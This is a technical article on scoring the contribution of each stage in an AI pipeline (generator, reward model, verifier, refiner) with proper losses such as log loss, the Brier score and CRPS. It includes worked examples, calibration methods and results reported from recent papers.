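# Which loss functions let credit for improvements add up across a pipeline of AI components

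## Pipelines, forecasts and the three losses

An AI pipeline is a chain of components that work on one problem in turn, each starting from the previous one's output. Teams tend to build pipelines one stage at a time, starting with a model that proposes answers, then adding stages that rank, check and repair them. Once the system has improved, a team may want to know how much each stage contributed, perhaps because every stage costs money to run and one may be doing nothing. A loss function takes a forecast and the actual outcome and returns a penalty. A stage that improves the forecast lowers the penalty, and the size of the drop is a natural measure of the stage's contribution. The choice of loss function determines in what sense those drops add up.

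Four components are common in these systems. The generator, usually a language model, writes one or more candidate answers. The reward model scores each candidate's quality with a single number. The verifier accepts or rejects a candidate, often with written objections. The refiner rewrites a rejected candidate to address those objections.

Real pipelines combine these roles in different ways. In *PARM* (2026), a generator samples 32 candidate formulations of an optimisation problem, and a reward model scores each one and passes the best to the next stage. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent whose generator, verifier and reviser loop until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. The verifier in *AI Mathematician* (2025) runs several reviews in parallel and rejects a proof if any of them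 finds it incorrect. A separate refiner then uses the comments to revise the proof. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback goes to the generator instead, so one model can be both generator and refiner.

### Credit by accuracy

Ablation, the usual way to credit a component, compares a system's accuracy with and without it. *VeriLogic* (2026) reports a typical case, a system that answers logic questions with the language model Qwen3-8B. Formalising the questions raised average accuracy from 80.70% to 90.00%. Reinforcement learning on the formalised questions raised it to 93.67%, and a refinement loop with feedback from Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, raised it to 96.53%. The gains of 9.30, 3.67 and 2.86 points sum to the full 15.83 because each is measured from the previous result.

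Shares that add up correctly may still not be meaningful. The same team tested a simpler version of the training with random rewards as a control, and the model still reached 91.94%. Roughly half of the 3.67 points may therefore have nothing to do with what the rewards measured.

Adding components can make a pipeline less accurate. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five add-ons to a language-model agent, including tool use, memory and planning. On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the agent with all five got 24% right, while the best combination of three got 43%. Passing work between stages can also lower accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the stages and their prompts fixed and changed only whether each stage could still see the original problem. The model gemma-3-12B solved 55.5% of mathematics problems when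 every stage could see the original problem and 15.0% when each stage saw only the previous stage's output.

The credit a stage receives also depends on the metric. *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (2026) scored each stage of a pipeline that groups software files into modules against the output of the previous stage. The iterative refinement stage ranked first under every metric, but the contributions of splitting, merging and file-level refinement varied by metric.

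Accuracy is an especially coarse measure for verifiers because it counts a withheld answer the same as a wrong one, and a large part of a verifier's job is knowing when to withhold an answer. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and that more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

One option, given these difficulties, is not to divide the credit. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) recommends this for its own eight-agent system, where claims should be limited to the whole pipeline until someone does the ablations. Forecasts offer a partial solution, because each stage can be scored separately if every stage's output implies a probability for the same outcome.

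### Target, forecast and loss

The target is the fixed outcome that every stage's forecast is about. If a generator has written four candidate answers, A, B, C and D, and exactly one is correct, the target is which one is correct. A forecast is a probability distribution over the possible values of the target, for example 1/2 on A, 1/4 on B and 1/8 each on C and D. Few components output such a distribution. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, and Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. These scores have to be converted into probabilities before they can serve as a forecast.

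Write $p_i$ for the forecast probability of value $i$ and $y$ for the value that turns out true. **Log loss** is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true value:

$$\ell_{\log}(p,y) = -\log p_y$$

If A is correct, the example forecast has a log loss of −log(1/2), which is 1 bit with the logarithm to base 2 or about 0.693 nats with the natural logarithm. The choice of base changes only the unit. If C is correct, the loss is 3 bits. A forecast that gives the true value a probability of zero has an infinite log loss.

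The **Brier score** adds up squared gaps over all the possible values, where $o_i$ is 1 for the true value and 0 for the rest:

$$\ell_{\text{Brier}}(p,y) = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

If A is correct, the example's score is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0156 = 0.344. If C is correct, it is 1.094. The score has no unit and ranges from 0 to 2.

Published figures need care because papers define scores differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome as a single squared gap, which is half the sum of the squared gaps for both values. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the sum over all values but treat scores as rewards, so all their signs are reversed.

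The **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS, is for numerical targets. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that the target is at most $x$, with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

For example, the target might be the number of hidden tests that a pipeline's program will fail. Suppose the forecast puts 1/2 on no failures, 1/4 on one and 1/4 on four, and the program fails one. Between 0 and 1, the forecast's cumulative probability is 0.5 and the step function is 0, so a squared gap of 0.25 over a width of 1 contributes 0.25. Between 1 and 4, the cumulative probability is 0.75 and the step function is 1, so a squared gap of 0.0625 over a width of 3 contributes 0.1875. The CRPS is the sum, 0.4375 tests. It has the same unit as the target,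 and Gneiting and Raftery note that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is certain of one value.

The CRPS depends on distance through the width. If the last quarter of the probability had been on two failures instead of four, the CRPS would have dropped to 0.3125, while log loss and the Brier score would have stayed the same. The CRPS therefore needs a target whose values have an order and distances between them, and candidate answers have neither. Numbering A to D from 1 to 4 would give the earlier forecast a CRPS of 0.328 with A correct. Swapping the numbers of A and B would change the CRPS to 0.141, even though the forecast is the same.

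### Proper losses

Let $q$ be the true probabilities and $L(p,q)$ the expected loss of forecast $p$ when outcomes follow $q$. A loss is proper if the true probabilities do at least as well as any other forecast:

$$L(q,q) \le L(p,q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, and so is the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean.

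An improper loss can give a stage credit for being overconfident. One such loss is one minus the probability assigned to the correct answer. Suppose the true probabilities for A to D are the 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the example, and a first stage reports exactly these. Its expected loss is 0.656. If a second stage learns nothing new but moves all the probability to A, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the second stage gets a credit of 0.156. Under the Brier score, the same change raises the expected loss from 0.656 to 1. Under log loss, the expected loss becomes infinite, because B, C or D is correct half of the time and the second stage gives each of them zero probability.

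Accuracy corresponds to a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery treat it as the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the forecast's most probable value occurs. In the example, any forecast that ranks A first has an expected error rate of one half, whether it gives A 30% or 99%. A stage that corrects badly exaggerated probabilities without changing the most probable value therefore gets no credit, even if a later stage needs the corrected probabilities.

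Under any proper loss, forecasting the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper losses can still rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Every stage of a real pipeline is an imperfect forecaster, so two teams using different proper losses on the same logs can rank the stages differently without either having made a mistake.

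### Generalised entropy and divergence

Every proper loss brings two further quantities with it. Its generalised entropy is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, the lowest that anyone can reach. Its divergence is the extra expected loss from using some other forecast:

$$H(q) = L(q,q), \qquad d(p,q) = L(p,q) - H(q)$$

So expected loss is entropy plus divergence, and the divergence is never negative because the loss is proper. For log loss, these are Shannon entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the Brier score, the entropy is the sum of $q_i(1-q_i)$ and the divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities.

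In the table, $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the true probabilities. The worked example for log loss and the Brier score has four candidates with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the forecast assigns 1/4 to each. In the CRPS example, the true probabilities of zero, one and four failed tests are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the forecast assigns probability 1 to zero failures.

| Loss | Generalised entropy | Divergence | Expected loss = entropy + divergence |
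|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\sum_i q_i \log q_i$ | $\sum_i q_i \log (q_i/p_i)$ | 2 = 1.75 + 0.25 bits |
| Brier score | $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$ | $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$ | 0.750 = 0.656 + 0.094 |
| CRPS | $\int G(1-G)\,dx$ | $\int (F-G)^2\,dx$ | 1.25 = 0.8125 + 0.4375 tests |

The Brier and CRPS divergences are symmetric, so swapping the forecast and the truth doesn't change them. Kullback-Leibler divergence can change when they are swapped. It is infinite if the forecast is certain of A and the truth is the 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 spread, but only one bit if the forecast is that spread and A is certain.

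What counts as the true probabilities depends on the information available. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a small example that also applies to a verifier. Applied to candidate answers, half have a 0.9 chance of being correct and the other half a 0.1 chance. A stage that cannot tell the two kinds apart can do no better than forecast 0.5 every time. That forecast matches the observed frequency perfectly, and its expected log loss is 0.693 nats. A verifier that can tell them apart, and reports 0.9 or 0.1, has an expected log loss of 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the average divergence between the uninformed forecast and the informed one. On the single-gap Brier score for yes-or-no outcomes, the loss drops from 0.25 to 0.09. The verifier gets credit for adding information, since the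 first stage's forecast could not have been improved with the information it had.

### The short answer

If every stage of a pipeline forecasts the same target and is credited with the amount it reduces the loss, the credits sum to the total improvement under any loss, including accuracy. The loss after one stage is the loss before the next, so the intermediate terms cancel.

Log loss alone gives two stronger kinds of additivity. First, it depends only on the probability given to the true answer, so a stage's credit is the logarithm of the factor by which it raised that probability. These credits add because the factors multiply along the pipeline. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) restates the classical result that, with more than two possible answers, log loss and its rescaled or shifted versions are the only strictly proper losses that depend on that probability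 alone. Second, when a forecast is made in two steps, first a broad category and then the exact value within it, the log losses of the two steps sum to the log loss of forecasting the value directly. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) derives log loss from three axioms: this two-step additivity, strict properness, and dependence on the true value's probability alone.

No loss makes credit independent of the order of the stages. If a reward model and a verifier detect the same flaw, whichever runs first gets the credit.

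## Turning reward models, verifiers and refiners into forecasts of one outcome

A stage's credit is the difference between two losses, and it is meaningful only if both losses are for forecasts of the same outcome. Few components output probabilities directly, and converting their outputs into probabilities requires questions with known answers, either to fit the conversion or to check it.

### Generators

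A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and many reasoning paths lead to the same answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the model's probability for an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it. There are too many paths to add up, so one estimates the sum by sampling the model repeatedly and counting the answers. If 30 of 50 samples end in A, 15 in B and 5 in C, the forecast is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

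Counting gives zero probability to any answer that never came up, so the log loss is infinite if that answer is true. Adding a small count to every possible answer before dividing by the total fixes this. The list of possible answers then has to stay the same for all later stages.

The frequencies describe what the model tends to write, which can be a poor guide to how often it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 samples at a time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Ding also scored agreement as if it were the probability that the majority answer is correct. GPT-4.1 had a single-gap Brier score of 0.42, and the best of the six combinations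 of model and prompt on GPQA had 0.26. A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than all six. A smaller check on three newer Claude models also suggested that agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy.

If a generator assigns probability 0.9 to answers that are right half of the time, its expected log loss on whether an answer is correct is 1.204 nats. Replacing 0.9 with 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.693 nats, so a second stage that did only this would get 0.511 nats of credit without examining any answers. It is better to recalibrate the generator's frequencies on labelled questions before crediting later stages, or to list the recalibration as its own stage.

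### Reward models

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which every candidate has a positive strength. The probability that a judge prefers one candidate to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. As Lambert explains, the reward score is the logarithm of the strength, so exponentiating the score recovers it. To update an incoming forecast $p_i$ with scores $r_i$, multiply each probability by the exponentiated score and divide by the total:

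$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{r_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\, e^{r_j}$$

The total $Z$ is the normaliser.

If the generator forecasts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.631, 0.3 × 7.389 = 2.217 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 3.948, gives the new forecast of 0.413, 0.562 and 0.025. If the reward model scores every sample separately, the multiplier for an answer is the average of $e^{r}$ over the samples that gave it.

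Adding a constant to every score still changes nothing, but the scale of the scores matters. In the formula, a score advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against another by 2.718, but training on preferences doesn't guarantee that it is that much evidence of correctness. Halving all the scores in the example leaves the reward model's ranking unchanged but puts A back ahead of B in the forecast, with 0.519 against 0.428. The scores therefore need a multiplier, which one can choose by minimising log loss on labelled questions.

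A common shortcut is to put each score through the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-r})$, and read the result as the probability that the answer is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tried this with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The resulting probability was 0.90, but the true rate was 0.47. They then applied Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of a probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by one fitted number and adds another. With 100 labelled answers, the Brier score was 0.217, a modest improvement on the score of about 0.249 from forecasting 0.47 for every answer. Their own company's model did better, at 0.184.

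*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a more flexible repair called isotonic regression, which fits a step function from scores to observed success rates and requires only that the function never decreases. It also warns that any such mapping goes out of date as the generator improves, because the distribution of scores shifts. A change in problem difficulty can also make the mapping inaccurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their model's calibration on problems of mixed difficulty, then applied it to problems that the generator mostly failed. The average forecast was 0.28, but the true success rate was 0.17.

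Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found a larger version of this problem in process reward models, which score a solution after each step of reasoning. Such a score can be read as the chance that the generator will reach a correct answer. They measured that chance directly by having the generator finish each partial solution many times. For one 7-billion-parameter generator on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the mean squared gap between score and measured chance was 0.414. Retraining the reward model's output layer reduced it to 0.069. On the easier MATH500 problems, retraining reduced the gap from 0.148 to 0.083. Simple rescaling of the scores, including isotonic regression, often failed on the AIME problems. Part of the problem is that the chance of success depends on the generator, and the reward model has no information about which generator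 is being used.

A calibrated probability of correctness still cannot be used directly in the update formula, because it already includes the base rate of the answers used for calibration. The incoming forecast also includes a base rate, so multiplying the two would count the base rate twice. Dividing the calibrated odds by the base-rate odds corrects this. With a base rate of 0.47, a calibrated probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 and the base-rate odds are 0.887, so the multiplier is 4.5.

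Some reward models output a probability of correctness by design. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers train with log loss on whether the finished answer was right. These models give a probability at every token (a short chunk of text). They are less common than Bradley-Terry models, and their probabilities need the same check against labelled answers.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

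An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gets its training signal only at the last token of a response, so its outputs before that are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models whose output at every token predicts the final reward. Write $r_k$ for the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score. The method adds two penalties to the usual preference loss $L_{BT}$, for both responses in each pair:

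$$L = L_{BT} + a_1 \sum_k (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2 + a_2 \sum_k (r_k - r_K)^2$$

The penalty with weight $a_1$ pulls each output towards the next one, and the penalty with weight $a_2$ pulls it towards the final score. Training treats the later value as fixed in both penalties, so that early outputs adjust to later ones without making the final score worse. The average squared gap is smallest when the prediction equals the mean, so each output should approach the expected final score given the text so far.

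Nikulkov tested this by having the model score the first half of each of two responses and checking whether the higher-scoring response was the one preferred in the data. The table gives accuracy at the midpoint and at the end of the response, with standard training and with the added penalties.

| Base model | Midpoint, standard | Midpoint, with penalties | End, standard | End, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
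| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The change in score from one token to the next is then a kind of credit within a single response, and the changes sum to the final score. In one example, a response listing Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

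The target here is the model's own final score, which still has to be converted into a forecast of correctness. The intermediate outputs only approximate the expected value of that score, and Nikulkov found that the errors shrink as the response gets longer but do not disappear. The expected score also depends on which generator will write the rest of the response, a problem Park and colleagues also encountered.

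### Scores under best-of-N selection

Many pipelines use reward scores only to choose: the generator writes N candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied what calibration means in this setting. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the probability that a candidate at that rank is correct. The probability that the winner is correct is

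$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

This formula depends only on ranks, so a recalibration that keeps the order of the scores can change the probability assigned to the winner but not which candidate wins. As $N$ grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ quickly concentrates on the highest scores. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model could be well calibrated on average and badly wrong about that 1%, so anyone who needs a forecast for the selected answer should measure success rates among winners, at the $N$ the pipeline uses.

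Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidate responses per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of candidates by score was right at least as often as the average candidate. In the other six, all on a set of programming problems called MBPP+, the top eighth did worse. With the reward model Starling-7B, choosing from 32 candidates instead of one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share peaked at two candidates and then fell by 5.9 points.

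Exponentiating scores assumes that a higher score always means a better chance of being right. In those six cases, this assumption fails among the highest scores, where selection takes place, so the update would move probability towards worse answers. Isotonic regression could flatten the relationship between score and accuracy there, but could not make it slope downwards. Gui and colleagues instead limited N, the number of candidates, choosing the limit on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Across the six cases, this raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as their tail measure did, so a team that already tracks ranking accuracy would probably have noticed the problem. The tail measure also helps identify which values of N are at risk.

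### Verifiers and the normaliser

Two measured rates describe a verifier that passes or fails candidates. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct candidates that it passes, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong candidates that it passes. If $p$ is the incoming probability that a candidate is correct, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass, in the form that *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025) uses:

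$$p' = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

After dividing the top and bottom by FPR, TPR and FPR appear only as the ratio TPR/FPR, the likelihood ratio of a pass. A verifier that passes 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones has a ratio of 4. For a fail, the ratio is (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), here 1/4. When exactly one of several candidates is correct, we multiply each candidate's probability by its own ratio, then divide each product by the sum of the products. This is the reward model's update with a likelihood ratio in place of $e^{r}$, and it assumes that the verifier's errors on different candidates are independent.

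Suppose the verifier multiplies the weight of the correct answer by 4 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The normaliser is $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$, so the log-loss credit is $\ln 4 - \ln(1+3p)$.

| Incoming probability | Normaliser | Outgoing probability | Log-loss credit | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.308 | ln 4 − ln 1.3 = 1.124 nats | ln 4 = 1.386 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.727 | ln 4 − ln 2.2 = 0.598 nats | ln 4 = 1.386 |
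| 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.903 | ln 4 − ln 3.1 = 0.255 nats | ln 4 = 1.386 |

The verifier does the same thing in every row, yet it gets more than four times as much credit at a starting probability of 0.1 as at 0.7. A stage's credit can't exceed the loss remaining when it starts, which is 2.303 nats at 0.1 but only 0.357 nats at 0.7. If the verifier rejects the correct answer, its credit also differs, at −1.308 nats for 0.1 and −0.642 nats for 0.7.

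So even under log loss, a component's credit depends on what precedes it. A team that measures a verifier's credit in one pipeline cannot reuse that number for another, but it can reuse the likelihood ratio to calculate the credit at the new incoming probability.

The likelihood ratio itself carries over only if the two rates stay the same. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, confirmed on three sets of programming problems that false-positive rates rise as the generator gets more capable. If the false-positive rate in the example rose from 20% to 40%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2. For verifiers that pass everything scoring above a cut-off, Iyengar attributes the rise to the calibration of the cut-off. The rates need measuring again whenever the generator changes.

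Repeating a check adds less than the formula suggests, because the errors tend to repeat too. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Eight independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would multiply the odds by 65,536, which is far too much for judges that make the same errors. The safe approach is to treat the panel as one verifier and measure the TPR and FPR of its joint verdict. A majority vote can even have a lower likelihood ratio than a single judge, when voting raises the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. Iyengar found this on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

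If a verifier follows a reward model and both react to the same features of an answer, multiplying in the verifier's full ratio counts that evidence twice. Measuring the verifier's rates separately for each group of answers with similar incoming probabilities reduces the problem. Both can react to question difficulty, for example. On a set of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar found that the generator more often solved the tasks with higher average verifier scores, so part of the verifier's apparent skill at judging answers was information about which tasks were easy.

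### Refiners and the changing target

Unlike a reward model or verifier, a refiner changes the candidate. If the target is "this draft is correct", the rewrite also changes the target. The forecasts before and after the refiner are then about different drafts, so the difference between their losses is not a stage credit.

The result can have the wrong sign. Suppose the first draft is wrong and the pipeline gave it a 1% chance of being correct. The log loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.010 nats, since the forecast was nearly perfect. The refiner then corrects the draft, and the pipeline gives the new version a 90% chance of being correct, for a log loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the refiner a credit of −0.095 nats for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

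One remedy is to forecast the true answer to the question, which the refiner cannot change. Suppose the true answer is 12. Before refinement, the pipeline's forecast gives 12 a probability of 0.1, with most of the rest on the draft's answer, 17. After refinement, it gives 12 a probability of 0.6. The refiner's credit is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.792 nats. To get the second forecast, one can run the refiner many times on the same draft, count the answers and recalibrate the frequencies, as for a generator. This remedy works well for multiple-choice questions and numerical answers, but not for proofs or programs, where many different texts can be correct.

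For those, the practical alternative to forecast losses is to count how often revision fixes a draft and how often it breaks one. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report both rates for mathematics problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to check solutions forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, running Python code where needed. A second model uses the verifier's critique to rewrite the solution, and the cycle repeats. In the table, the first number in each pair is the correction rate, the share of problems that went from wrong to right in that round. The second is the degradation rate, the share that went from right to wrong.

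| Problem set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Accuracy after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 41.6% / 0.6% | 2.4% / 1.2% | 1.8% / 1.2% | 89.8% |
| GSM8K | 14.5% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.9% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Gaokao2023 | 40.3% / 1.8% | 3.4% / 2.3% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 76.4% |
| AIME24 | 26.7% / 3.3% | 0.0% / 6.7% | 3.3% / 3.3% | 33.0% |

The paper describes the correction rate as a percentage of wrong solutions, but the numbers are consistent only if both rates are percentages of all problems. Correction minus degradation then equals the change in accuracy. On that reading, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.0% to 88.0% after one round, although the paper prints 84.2%. The first round fixed about 78% of the wrong solutions (41.6 of 53.0 points), and the second fixed 20% of those that remained (2.4 of 12.0 points). On GSM8K and AIME24, the second round made more correct solutions wrong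 than it fixed, so a team using this verifier on similar problems might reasonably stop after one.

Reporting the two rates separately also shows changes that cancel out in the accuracy figure. When Llama3.1-8B-Instruct served as the verifier, accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 58.4% to 58.8% in the third round, because revision corrected the answers to 4.0% of the problems but turned correct answers into wrong ones on 3.6%. A pipeline that could identify which drafts to leave unrevised would have kept most of the 4.0-point gain.

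The rates depend on both the verifier and the refiner. Zhang and colleagues gave every verifier the same initial solutions, so differences between verifiers reflect the quality of their critiques. To measure what the refiner contributes on its own, they would also have needed a run in which it revised its solutions without a critique.

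## Scoring a stage by the loss it removes

Once every stage forecasts the same target, crediting a stage takes one subtraction. Let $p_0$ be a baseline forecast, $p_t$ the forecast after stage $t$, $y$ the true value and $\ell$ a loss. The stage credit is the loss of the forecast entering the stage minus the loss of the forecast leaving it:

$$c_t = \ell(p_{t-1}, y) - \ell(p_t, y)$$

A positive credit means that the stage improved the forecast. Summed over all $T$ stages, the intermediate losses cancel:

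$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = \ell(p_0, y) - \ell(p_T, y)$$

This cancelling is called telescoping, and it works for every loss, proper or not. It requires only that the target and the loss stay the same, that each stage starts from the forecast the previous stage produced, and that the losses are finite. Log loss can break the last condition. If one stage gives the true answer zero probability and a later stage raises that probability above zero, their credits are minus infinity and plus infinity, and the sum is undefined.

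### Four candidates, four stages

Suppose a question has four candidate numerical answers, A = 10, B = 11, C = 14 and D = 20, and A is correct. The baseline gives each candidate the same probability, and the generator's sampled answers favour B. The reward model then doubles A's weight relative to the others. The verifier rejects B, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Finally, the refiner moves some probability from C and D to A.

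| Forecast after | A (10) | B (11) | C (14) | D (20) | Log loss | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 1.688 |
| Generator | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.204 | 0.700 | 0.820 |
| Reward model | 0.462 | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.077 | 0.773 | 0.414 | 0.485 |
| Verifier | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.405 | 0.173 | 0.519 |
| Refiner | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.223 | 0.060 | 0.220 |

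Each row's credits are the losses in the row above minus its own losses. Log loss is in nats, and CRPS is in the units of the answer.

| Stage | Log-loss credit | Brier credit | CRPS credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.182 | 0.050 | 0.868 |
| Reward model | 0.431 | 0.286 | 0.335 |
| Verifier | 0.368 | 0.241 | −0.033 |
| Refiner | 0.182 | 0.113 | 0.299 |
| Total | 1.163 | 0.690 | 1.468 |

All three columns add up, apart from rounding in the last digit of the CRPS column, but they divide the improvement differently. The generator gets 16% of the total under log loss, 7% under the Brier score and 59% under CRPS. It raised the probability of the true answer only from 0.25 to 0.30, but it also moved a lot of probability from 20 to 11, which is much closer to the truth, and only CRPS takes that distance into account.

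The verifier was right to reject B, yet its CRPS credit is negative. Part of B's probability went to A, which lowered the loss between 10 and 11 by 0.179. The rest went to C and D, which are further from the truth than B. That raised the loss by 0.174 between 11 and 14 and by 0.039 between 14 and 20, which together slightly exceed the reduction.

This is consistent with CRPS being proper, because properness concerns averages over outcomes. If the verifier's outgoing probabilities are accurate, A is true in two thirds of such cases, C in two ninths and D in one ninth. The verifier's credit would be 0.172 if C were true and 0.582 if D were true, so its average credit over the three outcomes is 0.081. A team reading logs can therefore expect some stages that help on average to have negative credit in individual cases.

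Adding up is also no evidence that a loss is good. One minus the probability of the correct answer is an improper loss that can favour overconfidence, yet its credits of 0.050, 0.162, 0.205 and 0.133 sum to the total drop of 0.55. Credits based on accuracy add up too. A random pick from the baseline is right a quarter of the time, the generator's most probable answer is wrong, and the most probable answer after every later stage is A, which is correct. The credits are −0.25, 1, 0 and 0, so the reward model gets more than the whole improvement and the verifier and refiner get nothing.

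### What earns credit on average

A stage can lower the expected loss by adding information or by correcting probabilities that misstated the information already there. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate the two with a decomposition that holds for any proper loss. Take a forecast $p$ based on some information, and write $Q_1$ for the true probabilities given that information. Write $Q_2$ for the true probabilities given richer information that includes the first. With $d$ for the loss's divergence and $H$ for its generalised entropy, the expected loss is

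$$E[\ell(p,y)] = \underbrace{E[d(p,Q_1)]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{E[d(Q_1,Q_2)]}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{E[H(Q_2)]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}$$

The proof splits expected loss into divergence and entropy twice. The first split gives the divergence of $p$ from $Q_1$ plus the entropy of $Q_1$. That entropy is the expected loss of forecasting $Q_1$, so splitting it the same way with the richer information gives the last two terms. The first term is miscalibration in the strict sense when the first information is the forecast itself.

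In the earlier example, half the candidates have a 0.9 chance of being correct and half have a 0.1 chance. Suppose a first stage cannot tell the two kinds apart and forecasts 0.7 for every candidate, although only half are correct. Its expected log loss is 0.780 nats, of which 0.087 comes from miscalibration, 0.368 from lost information and 0.325 from remaining uncertainty. Under the single-gap Brier score, the three parts are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, for a total of 0.29.

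Now suppose a second stage has the richer information and turns $p$ into $p'$. Subtracting its expected loss from the first stage's gives the expected credit:

$$E[c] = E[d(p,Q_1)] + E[d(Q_1,Q_2)] - E[d(p',Q_2)]$$

The stage gets credit for the miscalibration it inherited and the information it added, and loses credit for miscalibration in its own output. If its output equals $Q_2$, the last term is zero. The other two terms are never negative under a proper loss, so a calibrated stage that adds to the information it received cannot have negative expected credit.

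The first term is the credit a stage can get just by recalibrating, as with the overconfident generator earlier. In the example, replacing every 0.7 with 0.5 reduces the loss by 0.087 nats. If a verifier that reports 0.9 or 0.1 comes directly after the miscalibrated first stage, it receives 0.455 nats of credit, but only 0.368 of that is for the information it adds.

A stage also has to keep the information it received. If a stage takes in accurate forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 and returns 0.5 for everything, its output is perfectly calibrated, but its expected credit is −0.368 nats. This can happen to a verifier that examines the draft but ignores the earlier forecast.

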